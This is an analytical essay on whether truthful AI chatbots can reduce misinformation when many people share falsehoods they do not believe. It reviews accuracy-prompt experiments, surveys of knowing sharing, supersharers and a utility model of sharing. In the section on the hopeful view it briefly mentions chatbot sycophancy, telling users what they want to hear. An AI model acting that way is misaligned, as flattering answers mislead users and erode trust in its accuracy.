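# Can Truthful AI Improve Public Epistemics When People Knowingly Share Falsehoods?

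## The question and the argument behind it

Truthful AI, meaning AI systems that avoid stating falsehoods, is one proposed remedy for the spread of false claims online. Many people already ask chatbots factual questions, and accurate answers should leave them with fewer mistaken beliefs. How much that would reduce the spread of falsehoods depends on why people share them. Some people share false claims because they believe them, but others share claims they would call false if asked.

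In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed 36 news headlines, half of them false, to about 1,000 American social media users who would consider sharing political content. Some participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing them. One false headline was "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests". Of the Republicans in each group, 15.7% rated it accurate and 51.1% said they would consider sharing it. Across all the false headlines that favoured a participant's own party, the first group rated 18.2% accurate and the second would consider sharing 37.4%.

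Those percentages come from two separate groups, because the researchers randomly assigned each participant to either the accuracy question or the sharing question. Random assignment should make the groups roughly alike, so their answers can be compared. If every Republican who believed the caravan headline would also have considered sharing it, believers account for 15.7 of the 51.1 percentage points. That leaves about 35% of Republicans in the sample who would consider sharing the headline but would have answered "no" if asked whether it was accurate. The number is higher if some believers would not have considered sharing it.

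So more people would share the headline than believe it. It does not follow that any one person shared it knowing it was false, or even would have. Participants could answer only yes or no, so someone with no idea had to pick one. The instructions asked whether the headlines described a real event "in an accurate and unbiased way", so a "no" could also mean that the headline seemed slanted. Most importantly, being asked about accuracy makes people think about it, and the sharing group may never have done so. Pennycook and colleagues leave open what people believe before they think about accuracy. They may have no belief either way, or they may assume that what they read is true until they stop to consider it.

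Whoever wrote the caravan story knew it was false. The fact-checking site Snopes traced it to an article that the website Daily World Update published on 1 May 2018, in which Mexican authorities find 500 ISIS soldiers asleep beside their suicide belts. The website carries the disclaimer "Everything on this website is fiction." A false claim can therefore start with someone who knows it is false, pass through people who never considered whether it was true, and reach readers who believe it.

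### The terms

A fact-check is a published investigation of whether a particular claim is true. The Snopes page on the caravan story has the usual form: the claim, a rating ("False") and an account of where the claim came from.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it, and disinformation is the kind that someone spreads in order to deceive or do harm. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) makes roughly this distinction, and uses "misinformation" wherever the intent is unknown or irrelevant. *Online COVID-19 Misinformation and Infodemic Governance During the Peak Pandemic Period*, a 2026 review of 100 studies, found that researchers define the two words differently, and warns that intent is hard to infer from content alone. Neither word specifies whether the sharer believes the information. Someone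 who forwards the caravan story to friends as an example of a ridiculous hoax knows that it is false and deceives nobody.

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a huge collection of it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are chatbots that run on such models.

Public epistemics means how well a society forms accurate beliefs, knows whom to trust, and holds speakers to account for what they say. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea, humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep a healthy information environment. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, connects the idea to decisions, arguing that the people who make important ones should have unbiased beliefs that take in as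 much of the evidence as is practical. Accountability is easy to overlook, but a society could have fairly accurate beliefs and still fail to hold liars to account.

### The hope and the argument against it

The journalist Dylan Matthews states the hope clearly in *Pro-social media*. He divides communication technologies into those that make people's views of reality diverge, such as the printing press and social media, and those that make them converge, such as American network television when three companies supplied nearly all of the news. He puts language models in the second group because their developers train them on very similar text, and they give everyone much the same answer until a user adds context. His example comes from X, where users asked Grok about video of a fatal shooting by an immigration agent in Minneapolis. Although Elon Musk's company built Grok, its answer displeased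 many of the conservatives in the thread. Matthews also quotes the philosopher Dan Williams: "Whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it." Williams thinks language models return some influence to experts.

Matthews calls the theory provisional. He concedes that people who ask a chatbot a question don't have to defer to its answer, and he worries about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Yang and colleagues are also cautious. They think AI could improve epistemics to an unprecedented degree, but that this won't happen by default.

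The pessimist worries instead about users who never believed the caravan story. Even if the chatbot is accurate and these users accept every word, it has told them nothing that would stop them from sharing the story.

People first made this complaint about human fact-checkers. Marwick argues in *Why Do People Share Fake News?* that sites such as Snopes and Politifact misunderstand both what political information is for in social life and how and why people change their political opinions. Readers interested in AI have made a similar point. One suggested in a comment on a Forethought newsletter that most of the task of collective epistemics may be motivating people to try to understand things accurately rather than retreat into "tribal cognition".

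Written out in steps, the pessimistic argument runs:

1. Much sharing of falsehoods does not come from false belief.
2. Truthful AI helps only by correcting false beliefs.
3. So truthful AI leaves that sharing untouched.
4. Public epistemics cannot improve much while that sharing continues.
5. So truthful AI cannot improve public epistemics much.

Step 3 follows from premises 1 and 2, and the conclusion follows from step 3 and premise 4. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject or weaken premise 1, 2 or 4. "Much" in premise 1 could mean a tenth of all false sharing or nine tenths, and premise 4 is far more believable if it means nine tenths.

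Even if the argument fails, there are other reasons to expect only modest benefits from truthful AI. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, because most people follow little political news and public opinion is hard to change for long. That prediction does not depend on whether people believe what they share.

### What would make each premise true or false

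Premise 1, that much false sharing does not come from false belief, is an empirical claim about why people share falsehoods. Pennycook and colleagues distinguish three explanations: the person may be confused about what is true, may care more about something other than truth (such as party), or may not be thinking about accuracy. Premise 1 is true as long as the last two explain a large part of false sharing.

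An analysis of Twitter users in Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news* concludes that people share false news less out of ignorance than because of partisanship and the supply of stories that partisans can use against their opponents. But partisans may sincerely believe what they share. The Irish Examiner's *Why people believe misinformation even when they are told the facts* describes a case from Marwick's research in which a strongly conservative mother kept sharing false stories about Hillary Clinton after her daughter challenged them. The mother may have known the stories were false and not cared, or she may equally have thought her daughter was wrong. In the second case, her false belief survived correction, which is a different problem for truthful AI from people knowingly sharing falsehoods.

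Motives also vary by place. *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025), a study of low-income adults, found that participants shared unverified claims mainly because they felt a duty to warn others about scams and physical dangers. Some felt regret and sent corrections when a claim turned out to be false. Their reasoning was something like "this might be true, and if it is, my family should know", so a quick, accurate answer could well change what they send. Premise 1 may be truer of American partisans than of these participants.

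Premise 2 is that truthful AI helps only by correcting false beliefs. Most discussion of AI and misinformation is about belief. For example, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied whether conversations with a language model raise or lower people's belief in conspiracy theories. The premise would be true if a true statement could affect sharing only by changing what the person about to share believes, but it can also affect what they pay attention to and how others would judge them for sharing.

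The first possible reason is inattention. A person who would call the caravan story false on reflection needs only a prompt to reflect, and an AI system could supply one by asking a question. *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) compared several measures on Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections. Making users aware of misinformation in general did more than fact-checking to cut the sharing of false news while raising the sharing of true news. The study tested messages rather than chatbots, so it shows that sharing can change without a correction of the particular claim, but not whether an AI system would be good at changing it.

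Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, argues that speakers stay truthful largely because others notice falsehoods and think less of whoever spread them. Reposting weakens this pressure because people who repost can always say they were only passing the message along. A public correction beneath a post might restore some of the pressure, even if it tells the poster nothing new, because the poster's followers can read it. The same correction in a private chat would not affect the poster's reputation. Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends partly on where people put the AI and on whether the poster's followers mind falsehoods. If they reward loyalty and don't mind inaccuracy, even a public correction would put little pressure on the poster.

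Premises 1 and 2 are in tension. Premise 1 is easiest to defend if it covers everyone who shares without believing, including the large and vague class of people who were not thinking. But a well-timed question might influence those people, which makes premise 2 look weak. If the pessimist narrows premise 1 to people who are fully aware that a claim is false and want to share it anyway, premise 2 becomes more plausible, though the social consequences of sharing falsehoods still count against it. The pessimist must then show that this narrower group accounts for much of the false sharing, and the caravan figures cannot show that.

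Premise 4, that public epistemics cannot improve much while such sharing continues, leaves out the audience, who may believe a post even when the sharer does not. A 2018 profile in the Press Herald describes a man named Blair, who invented absurd political stories on a Facebook page to mock the far right. He posted 14 disclaimers, among them "Nothing on this page is real". Thousands of people shared the stories anyway, and most of them did not recognise the satire. A truthful AI could have told his readers that the stories were false, which Blair already knew. If enough readers check what they see, their beliefs can improve even if Blair and people like him post as much as before.

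Researchers disagree about how much misinformation damages its audience's beliefs. Pennycook and colleagues cite earlier work in which reading a false post, even a very implausible one, made it seem truer later. Marsili points to studies that leave it unclear whether seeing misinformation produces false beliefs or whether people who already hold such beliefs seek it out. He adds that a small minority of users consume and share most misinformation, and that estimates of its share of people's news range from 1% to 19.4%. If exposure changes few minds, there is a second reason to doubt premise 4, because the sharing that truthful AI fails to stop was doing less damage to belief than the pessimist supposed. Truthful AI would also have less damage to undo.

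The pessimist can reply that belief is only part of public epistemics. Marsili notes that the mere impression that misinformation is everywhere lowers trust in the media and makes people less willing to read credible news. And if people can repeat claims they know to be false without consequence, society is failing to hold speakers to account, even if every reader privately checks the claims and rejects them.

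## What it means to share a falsehood knowingly

Knowing sharing means passing on a claim while believing it false. "Knowing" is slightly too strong a word, because people can be wrong about what is false. Someone who forwards an accurate story believing it is a hoax has the same attitude as someone who forwards the caravan story believing that it is one. The definition is based on belief because researchers can only ask sharers what they believe.

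The pessimist's first premise takes in everyone who shares a falsehood without believing it, which is a mixed group. Suppose that five people repost the headline about caravan members with suicide vests:

- One believes it.
- One doubts it. He has seen similar stories collapse and thinks this one might too, but he hasn't ruled it out.
- One has not considered whether it is true. She read it, felt angry and pressed the button.
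- One does not care whether it is true. He would have posted it either way.
- One believes it is false and posts it anyway.

A person shares a false story knowingly only if they believe it is false; doubting it is not enough. There is no obvious point at which doubt becomes disbelief, though someone who gives the story a 40% chance of being true clearly doubts it and someone who gives it a 1% chance clearly disbelieves it.

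Not caring differs from the other states because it describes a person's motive, not their belief. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, from the bullshitter, who says whatever suits the purpose without regard for whether it is true. Someone who doesn't care whether a claim is true can therefore still believe it. In *Why Do People Share Political Information and Misinformation Online?*, Perach, Joyner and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users why they had shared political stories that fact-checkers had disputed. One replied that the story had seemed correct, but that if it wasn't, sharing it "wasn't that heinous". A chatbot could correct this person's belief and quite possibly not change what they share. So the number of sharers who believe a falsehood is higher than the number of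 them who would stop once corrected.

### False in detail, true in gist

Some people concede that a claim is literally false and defend it anyway, because they think its general message is true. In a 2018 paper, *It Could Have Been True*, Daniel Effron showed Americans false political claims and told them the claims were false. One was that Donald Trump's inauguration had drawn a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's. Another, which appealed to Trump's opponents, was that he had removed a bust of Martin Luther King from the Oval Office. Effron first asked half of the participants to imagine how each claim could have been true, for instance if better weather had brought a bigger crowd. Those participants judged the falsehoods less unethical to tell, and the effect was larger and more reliable when the falsehood suited their own politics.

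Participants in the experiment did not have to change their minds about the facts to become more forgiving. But Effron measured moral judgments, not sharing, so concluding that people who excuse a falsehood will also spread it requires a further inference. Langdon, Helgason, Qiu and Effron make that inference in a 2024 review whose title begins "It's not literally true, but you get the gist".

In a well-known example from October 2024, an AI-generated picture of a crying girl in a boat, holding a puppy, spread on social media after Hurricane Helene had flooded parts of the south-eastern United States. Amy Kremer, who represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee, posted it on X, and other users told her that it wasn't a real photograph. She answered that she didn't know where the picture came from and that "honestly, it doesn't matter". She wrote that she would leave it up because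 it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain" that people were living through.

This case is hard to place in the list. When Kremer first posted the picture, she apparently took it for a photograph, which makes her a believer. She made a separate decision to leave it up after people had told her the truth. In her reply, she never quite admitted that the picture was artificial. She said its origin doesn't matter, which sounds like indifference, and called it emblematic, which is a defence of the gist. If a researcher had asked her to choose one category, she might honestly have chosen any of three.

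A truthful AI could have told Kremer that the picture was artificial, but other users had already done so. If she had asked it about the gist, it would have agreed with her, because the storm did cause terrible suffering. But other people used the same picture to suggest that the government had abandoned the victims, a different and much more disputable message. The gist of a picture is whatever the sharer says it is, and the sharer can decide that after someone has challenged the literal claim. The gist of the caravan story is roughly that dangerous people were travelling with the migrants. An AI system could offer evidence about that, but a vague claim is harder to refute than a story about 500 arrests.

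### Warnings sent just in case

The list also has to cover the adults in *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan*, who forwarded unchecked warnings out of a sense of duty. One participant estimated that checking a story properly against the main news channels took 15 to 20 minutes, and several accepted whatever a close contact sent them. Most seem to have believed what they shared on trust, without verifying it. They also cared whether it was true. One said, "Even if I have a doubt, I stay quiet", and some feared that spreading religious falsehoods would make them sinners.

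The duty to warn does raise an awkward possibility, however. Suppose a woman thinks there is only a one in five chance that a warning about a phone scam is true. She thinks it is probably false. But if it is true, forwarding it could save her cousin a month's wages, and if it is false, it costs him a minute of worry. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is true, *H* the harm that a true warning prevents and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Forwarding does more good than harm on average whenever

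*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If *H* is 50 times *C*, she should forward any warning that has more than about a 2% chance of being true. She might count as a knowing sharer under a strict reading of the definition, but she is trying to protect someone, and she deceives nobody if she adds that she isn't sure.

A reliable answer that the scam doesn't exist would lower *p* from 20% to nearly zero, and she would have no reason to send the message. So some people who think a claim is probably false still lack information.

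### What a repost commits the sharer to

Observers usually have to guess a sharer's state of mind from the post itself, and a repost gives them little evidence. A person who says "the police arrested 500 people" has fairly clearly vouched for the claim, but someone who reposts it may not have. The Prindle Institute's *Retweets, Endorsements, and Indirect Speech Acts* gives the example of a man who tweets a promise to his partner to clean his house every day in August. A friend who retweets it hasn't promised to clean anything. The article suggests that the nearest offline equivalents of reposting are quoting someone and pointing at something, which people do for many reasons. A repost of the caravan story could endorse it, report that it is going around, or make fun of anyone who would believe it.

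Marsili separates ambiguity about what a repost means from ambiguity about the norms that govern it. It is unclear whether a repost expresses agreement or something weaker. People have also had generations to settle the obligations that come with a promise or an assertion, but they are still working out those that come with a repost.

His example is Donald Trump, who retweeted invented crime statistics about black Americans from a neo-Nazi account. When an interviewer challenged him, Trump replied, "Bill, am I gonna check every statistic? All it was is a retweet." He exploits both ambiguities, first to deny that he had a duty to check the figures and then to deny that he had endorsed them. Cardiff University's *Sharing bullshit on social media* says it is fairly obvious that Trump meant the retweets to pass for reliable information, but points out that he couldn't have brushed off the criticism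 so easily if he had written the numbers himself.

Trump's defence also leaves open whether he trusted the figures, never thought about them or knew they were invented. Anyone who reposts can use the same defence, and by Marsili's account retweets make up about half of what people post on Twitter. Marsili, Lana-Blond and Kneer ran four studies in *Posting and Reposting* (2025) to test whether reposting a falsehood damages a person's reputation less than posting it. Marsili describes the support they found for this as tentative.

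Some users write in their profiles that a retweet is not an endorsement. *Do Retweets indicate Interest, Trust, Agreement?* (2014) found 384 Twitter accounts whose profiles mentioned retweets and endorsement together. People in the media ran just over half of them, and politicians about a quarter. The paper argues that users would not need the disclaimer unless others were likely to read a retweet as agreement. That is a reasonable inference about audiences, but it doesn't establish what the person retweeting had in mind, which we would need to know to count knowing sharers.

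### How many people say they do it

For *Who knowingly shares false political information online?*, Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,001 American adults in May and June 2022. Fourteen per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they share political information on social media "even though I believe it may be false".

Because the question includes the word "may", someone who doubts a story and shares it anyway could truthfully agree, and so could the woman with the scam warning. People often cite the 14% figure as the share of Americans who knowingly spread falsehoods, and Littrell and colleagues describe the shared information as what respondents "believe is false". They also acknowledge some of the ambiguity, taking agreement to mean at the mildest the kind of carefree disregard for the truth that Frankfurt described, and at worst an admission of lying. If everyone answered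 sincerely, 14% would be an upper limit on knowing sharing in this sample, because it includes an unknown number of people who were only doubtful or indifferent.

*Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media* (Buchanan, Perach and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies, with 1,916 American participants in total, that asked whether people had ever shared a political news story that they thought "AT THE TIME" was made up. Between 9% and 13% said yes, depending on the study, and between 16% and 26% said they had shared a story that they later found out was made up.

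Because the question asks whether people have "ever" done it, someone who did it once in 2016 counts the same as someone who does it every day. In two of the studies, researchers also asked about the past month. About 2% said they had shared news they thought was made up, and another 3% to 5% said they had knowingly shared something exaggerated. These results suggest that roughly one in ten American social media users will admit to having done this at some point, but far fewer will say they did it recently.

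One of the four studies comes closer to measuring how often people knowingly share falsehoods. Buchanan and colleagues showed 627 Trump voters five false and five true headlines, all favourable to the right, and asked which they would consider sharing. Then they asked the same people how likely each headline was to be true. On average, participants were willing to share 1.89 of the five false headlines and rated 0.53 of those, or 28%, as probably untrue.

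Unlike the caravan figures, these come from people who answered both questions. But the sharing question came first, so some participants may have considered whether a headline was true only when the researchers asked. Others may have rated a headline as true to avoid looking inconsistent. The 28% therefore includes both people who disbelieved the headline from the start and people who hadn't thought about whether it was true, and the study can't distinguish between them.

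### Jokers, careless answers and shame

All of these numbers depend on people reporting honestly whether they knowingly share falsehoods. Shame should push the numbers down. Careless answers push them up, and even a few can badly distort the estimate when only a small minority does something. A respondent who ticks boxes at random on a five-point scale will land on "agree" or "strongly agree" two times in five, so if a tenth of the sample in the 14% survey had answered that way, they would have supplied 4 of the 14 percentage points.

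Littrell and colleagues screened for this with attention checks and a minimum completion time, but some odd results remained. According to *Appendix for "Who knowingly shares false information online?"* (2023), 7% of respondents said they got news from 8kun, a fringe message board, at least several times a week, and 14% agreed that society "should be burned to the ground". Some of these answers were surely sincere, but it is hard to believe that 7% of American adults regularly read 8kun.

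The same suspicion applies to the traits associated with admitting to the behaviour. Respondents who agreed with the sharing statement scored higher on narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy, sadism, paranoia, dogmatism and the "need for chaos", a wish to see the existing order destroyed. They were also more likely to support political violence and to want to run for office. Party and strength of partisanship made no significant difference. Littrell and colleagues think these findings fit together, and point out that the same people tended to agree that they had said mean things on social media "just for kicks".

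However, people who provoke strangers for fun might also enjoy giving outrageous answers to a survey, and people who agree with any statement they are shown would produce many of the same correlations. Admitted sharers were warmer towards Vladimir Putin and the QAnon conspiracy movement, and slightly warmer towards Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, an odd combination that could reflect indiscriminate agreement. But they were hardly more likely than anyone else to say that they followed politics, and indiscriminate agreement should have raised that answer too. Careless answering therefore probably explains some of the correlations but is unlikely to explain all of them.

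Buchanan and colleagues had a similar problem. The trait most consistently associated with sharing falsehoods in their studies was positive schizotypy, a tendency towards suspicion, magical thinking and unusual perceptions. They suggest that the association may arise partly because people high in this trait over-report sharing falsehoods.

In their last study, they also compared what people said they had shared with what they had actually shared, by checking the 100 most recent retweets of each of 113 Twitter users against fact-checks. Seventeen users had shared at least one false story without trying to debunk it. People who said they had shared falsehoods by accident had retweeted more of them, but people who said they had done so deliberately had not. Only 15 participants said they had shared falsehoods deliberately, which is too few to prove much, but the result gives no reason to think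 that people who admit to it are the ones who spread the most falsehoods.

Motives showed the same pattern. In an earlier one of the four studies, people who said they shared political material to attack or manipulate others were more likely to report having knowingly shared a made-up story, with each extra point on a five-point scale roughly doubling the odds. Among the Twitter users, this motive had no significant relationship with the number of false stories they had actually retweeted. Buchanan and colleagues suspect that the motive may affect how acceptable people think it is to share falsehoods, or how willing they are to admit it, more than it affects what they do. This explanation is uncertain because the Twitter study had 113 participants and could easily have missed a modest relationship.

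When the researchers asked 67 admitted deliberate sharers why they had shared one particular story, entertainment ranked first of six motives, fighting false information second, and attack last. Some respondents no doubt gave motives that made them look better, but others may have shared the story to expose it as false. Those people would meet the definition of knowing sharers without making public epistemics worse.

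Perach and colleagues asked people who had already shared a specific falsehood what they had thought of it at the time, rather than asking about their behaviour in general. Of 59 people, 43 said they had believed it, 6 said they had thought it false and 6 said that the degree of truth didn't matter. On its face, this is the best evidence against the pessimist's first premise, since about three quarters had believed what they shared. However, the researchers invited 2,300 users by public message, and only 60 took part. Someone who had knowingly posted a falsehood had good reason to ignore the message, or to say that the falsehood had seemed true.

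### A few people post most of it

Even a perfect survey would measure only the proportion of people who knowingly share falsehoods. The pessimist's argument depends on the proportion of posts, which can be very different. Among the 113 Twitter users, four people accounted for half of all the false retweets.

Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, found a much more extreme concentration in a much larger group. They matched 664,391 Twitter accounts to American voter records and followed them from August to November 2020. Only 2,107 of these users, about 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news. These supersharers were 58 years old on average, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans. The researchers found little sign of automation. On average, three quarters of a supersharer's posts were retweets, and supersharers most likely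 reached their high volume by persistently retweeting by hand.

The researchers counted as "fake news" any political link to a website that looks like a news outlet but lacks the editorial standards of one, so some of the linked stories may have been true. They say they don't know why supersharers post these links. Supersharers could be engaging in political activism, deliberately trying to misinform, or spreading falsehoods without meaning to.

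That gap matters for the pessimist's first premise. If we treat the links as false claims for the sake of argument, knowing sharing could account for at most 20% of the total if every supersharer believed what they posted, and at least 80% if they all knew the stories were false. This holds however many ordinary users admitted to knowing sharing. We can't tell from the surveys which case is closer to the truth, because a random sample of 2,000 people from that panel would contain about six supersharers.

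## Sharing without thinking about accuracy

People who share a false story have not always decided whether they believe it. In a 2020 interview, Donald Trump said, "It's not the tweets, it's the retweets that get you in trouble," explaining that people see something that looks good and don't investigate it. Pennycook and Rand (2022) quote the remark in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* because it fits their theory, the inattention account. They think most people would rather share true things than false ones, and can often tell which are which, but don't think about accuracy while scrolling.

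They put much of the blame on the setting. A social media feed mixes news with cat videos and family photos, for which accuracy doesn't matter, and many people open it to relax. Each post also shows how many people have liked and shared it, which draws attention to what friends will think.

### The account as an equation

Pennycook and colleagues turned the account into a utility model, an equation for how much a person expects to gain from sharing a post *x*:

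U(x) = −a₁β_F·F(x) + Σaᵢβᵢ·Cᵢ(x)

F(x) is how false the post seems to her, from 0 (totally true) to 1 (totally false). Each Cᵢ(x) is another quality of the post, such as how well it suits her party or how funny it is, and the sum runs over all of these. Her preferences are β_F, which is how much she dislikes sharing falsehoods, and the βᵢs, which are how much she cares about each of the other qualities. Each *a* is 1 if she is considering the corresponding quality at the moment and 0 if she isn't. In the simplest version, she shares the post whenever U is above zero.

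In standard economic models, every *a* is 1, so people weigh everything they care about in every decision. Pennycook and colleagues instead assume that a person can consider only *m* of the *k* qualities at once, so the *a*'s sum to *m*. (Pennycook and Rand's review gives the sum as *k*, apparently by mistake, since that would mean everyone considers every quality.) Preferences stay fixed, but attention can change from moment to moment.

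Suppose there are three qualities (accuracy, party and humour) and a person can consider two of them. A post is plainly false, suits her party perfectly and is very funny. She gives party a weight of 2 and humour a weight of 0. Whether she shares the post depends on how much she dislikes sharing falsehoods and on which two qualities she has in mind:

| What she considers | U if β_F = 3 | U if β_F = 1 |
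|---|---|---|
| Party and humour | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy and party | −1 | 1 |
| Accuracy and humour | −3 | −1 |

If β_F is 3, she shares the post when she overlooks accuracy but not when she considers it. A reminder to think about accuracy would stop her, even though it gives her no new information about the post. If β_F is 1, she shares the post whether or not she considers accuracy, as long as she is also thinking about party, so a reminder doesn't help. In this second case, she is the person the pessimist worries about, who sees that the story is false and likes that it helps her side.

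The bottom row shows that if a reminder pushes party out of her mind instead of humour, she won't share the post even when β_F is only 1. A successful reminder may therefore have worked by distracting people from party, so it doesn't prove that they care more about truth than about party. Pennycook and colleagues derive the case in which reminders do nothing by assuming a person who cares less about accuracy than about either party or humour. But their participants cared little about humour, so a reminder could have worked on them by distracting them from party.

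The first term of the equation multiplies attention (a₁), dislike of falsehood (β_F) and apparent falsity (F), so the term is zero if any of them is. An accuracy prompt (a message or question that makes people think about accuracy without saying what is true) changes a₁, and a truthful answer from a chatbot changes F, but neither changes β_F. Suppose β_F is 3 and the post seems only 60% false. Even if she considers accuracy along with party, U is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and she shares it. A chatbot that convinced her the post was entirely false would lower U to −1. But if she never thought about accuracy, she would have no reason to ask the chatbot, and its answer would not affect her decision.

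### Evidence that people overlook accuracy

The two groups in the caravan experiment differed far more than that one headline suggests. Pennycook and colleagues found that participants who judged accuracy called true headlines accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, while participants who were deciding what to share chose true headlines only 5.9 points more often. Party affected sharing more than it affected accuracy judgments. When a headline favoured a participant's own side, it was 10.1 points more likely to be called accurate in the first group and 19.3 points more likely to be chosen for sharing in the second.

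People could tell true headlines from false ones but made little use of this ability when deciding what to share. They might have forgotten about accuracy or not cared about it. When the researchers asked how important it was to share only accurate news, the most common answer was "extremely important", but people can easily say this to a researcher without meaning it.

Three further experiments offer a better test. Some participants began by rating the accuracy of a single non-political headline, which they were told was a pretest for another study. Everyone then said how likely they would be to share 20 or 24 political headlines on Facebook. Someone who already knows that a headline is false and doesn't mind sharing it should answer the same way with or without the opening question. Participants who rated accuracy first were less willing to share false headlines, but no less willing to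 share true ones. Asking how funny the first headline was had no such effect.

The opening question reduced sharing most for headlines that other people had rated least plausible. This fits the idea that prompts work by getting people to use what they already know. If so, prompts will help less with convincing falsehoods, because a person who stops to think about one may well conclude that it is true and share it. Besides a reminder, she needs information, which a truthful AI could provide.

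Pennycook and colleagues also estimated the weights in their equation from two of these experiments. Participants valued accuracy more than party in one and about as much in the other. Without a prompt, they considered accuracy an estimated 40% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second. However, the 40% estimate depends heavily on what the model assumes about attention. The researchers tried a variant in which people pay more attention to whatever they care about more. It fitted the data equally well and gave the same preferences, but the estimate fell from 40% to 7%.

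The model also uses the same preferences for everyone, so its estimates describe an average participant. The average person might care a good deal about truth even if most supersharers don't care at all.

### Where the 51%, 33% and 16% come from

In another experiment, Pennycook and colleagues tried to measure how much each explanation contributes. They recruited 710 Americans in August 2017 and based their main results on the roughly 400 who would consider sharing political content on Facebook. A control group only said which headlines they would share. The other group rated each headline's accuracy immediately before saying whether they would share it.

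The researchers assumed that a person who has just rated a headline can't be overlooking its accuracy, so any fall in false sharing must be the part that inattention had caused. Let s₀ be the fraction of false headlines that the control group would share, s₁ the fraction that the rating group would share, and *q* the proportion of the rating group's false shares that they had rated accurate. Then:

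- inattention = (s₀ − s₁) / s₀
- confusion = q × s₁ / s₀
- preference = (1 − q) × s₁ / s₀

For every 100 false headlines that the control group would have shared, the rating group would have shared about 49. The other 51 count as inattention. Of the 49, participants had rated about 33 as accurate, which counts as confusion, and 16 as inaccurate, which counts as a preference for sharing them anyway. The exact figures are 51.2%, 33.1% and 15.8%, and the 95% confidence interval for inattention runs from 38% to 62%. Pennycook and colleagues devised this analysis only after running the experiment, but it gave very similar results in both rounds.

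If the split is right, it supports one of the pessimist's premises but weakens another. About two thirds of the false sharing came from something other than false belief, as premise 1 requires. But most of that sharing stopped when people had to think about accuracy, even though no one corrected them. Only the remaining 16% of the false sharing supports the pessimist, and some of it came from people who merely doubted what they shared, because the researchers counted "not very accurate" as inaccurate.

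The 16% could be too low, however, because the formula can miss people who knowingly share falsehoods. Suppose a man knows that the caravan story is false and wants to share it because it will hurt the Democrats. In the control group, he says that he would share it. In the rating group, he has to call it inaccurate and then, seconds later, admit that he would share it. If he is embarrassed and says he wouldn't share it, the formula counts him as inattentive. If he calls the story accurate to justify sharing it, the formula counts him as confused.

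In one of the earlier experiments, which used the same 24 headlines, a single disguised question at the start reduced average willingness to share the false ones by about a fifth. Embarrassment is a poor explanation for that fall, because participants had little reason to connect the question with what came later. Rating every headline led to a much larger fall, of a half, although the two results aren't strictly comparable, since the first is an average on a six-point scale and the second is a count of headlines that people were likely to share. Rating every headline could have made people think about accuracy much more than rating one did, or it could have embarrassed some of them into not sharing.

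In *Self-certification*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2024) gave people less reason to hide their willingness to share falsehoods. They told American participants to win as many followers as possible on a simulated social network, where every shared post earned about 100 followers whether it was true or false. Some participants marked each post true or false just before deciding whether to share it. This did not significantly improve their sharing discernment, the difference between their willingness to share true posts and false ones. They were willing to share more posts than they had marked as true, apparently including some they had just marked as false.

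The experiment had only about 50 people in each group, and its instructions practically invited them to seek followers, so it can't show how common this is on real platforms. But it does suggest that the 16% could change with people's incentives. Real platforms reward sharing with attention, unlike a survey about hypothetical sharing.

A third group in the same experiment could share only the posts that they had marked as true. They could easily have lied in order to share a post, but they marked false posts as true no more often than the other group did, and their discernment improved. They seem to have been more willing to share a false post than to say that it was true. This gives some support to the 33% figure, since it suggests that few people call a headline accurate just so that they can share it.

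For these reasons, I think 16% is closer to a minimum than a best estimate. Other researchers put much more weight on motives. The American Psychological Association's 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites an analysis in which partisan thinking explained misinformation sharing better than any other single factor.

### How much prompts change in surveys

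In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined all 20 accuracy-prompt experiments their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompts lowered average willingness to share false headlines from 0.341 to 0.309. Willingness to share true headlines barely changed, from 0.396 to 0.404.

This result is both a 72% increase in discernment and a 10% cut in false sharing. The 72% figure is large mainly because the gap between true and false sharing was small to begin with. The 10% figure is more useful for estimating how many falsehoods other people will see.

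Pennycook and Rand included unpublished experiments, which avoided the usual problem of failed studies going unreported. If the model is right, prompts should have a larger effect on people who care more about accuracy, but the effect did not reliably depend on how much participants said they valued it. Perhaps what people say about accuracy is a poor measure of how much they care about it when they share.

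An independent team, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), repeated a Pennycook group experiment on COVID-19 headlines in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* They found no effect in the first 701 participants. After adding 882 more, they found a small effect, about half the size of the original, but they did not adjust their statistics for testing the data twice. The prompt in the original experiment had made people more willing to share true headlines, without changing their willingness to share false ones. In the repeat, it instead made people less willing to share false headlines and had no effect on true ones.

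Capraro and Celadin (2022) pointed out this mismatch and designed a different prompt, which asks sharers to endorse the accuracy of a headline. It reduced the sharing of false headlines and increased the sharing of true ones. The prompt may do more than direct attention to accuracy, because it also asks sharers to take some responsibility for the claim, as does the rule that people may share only what they have marked as true.

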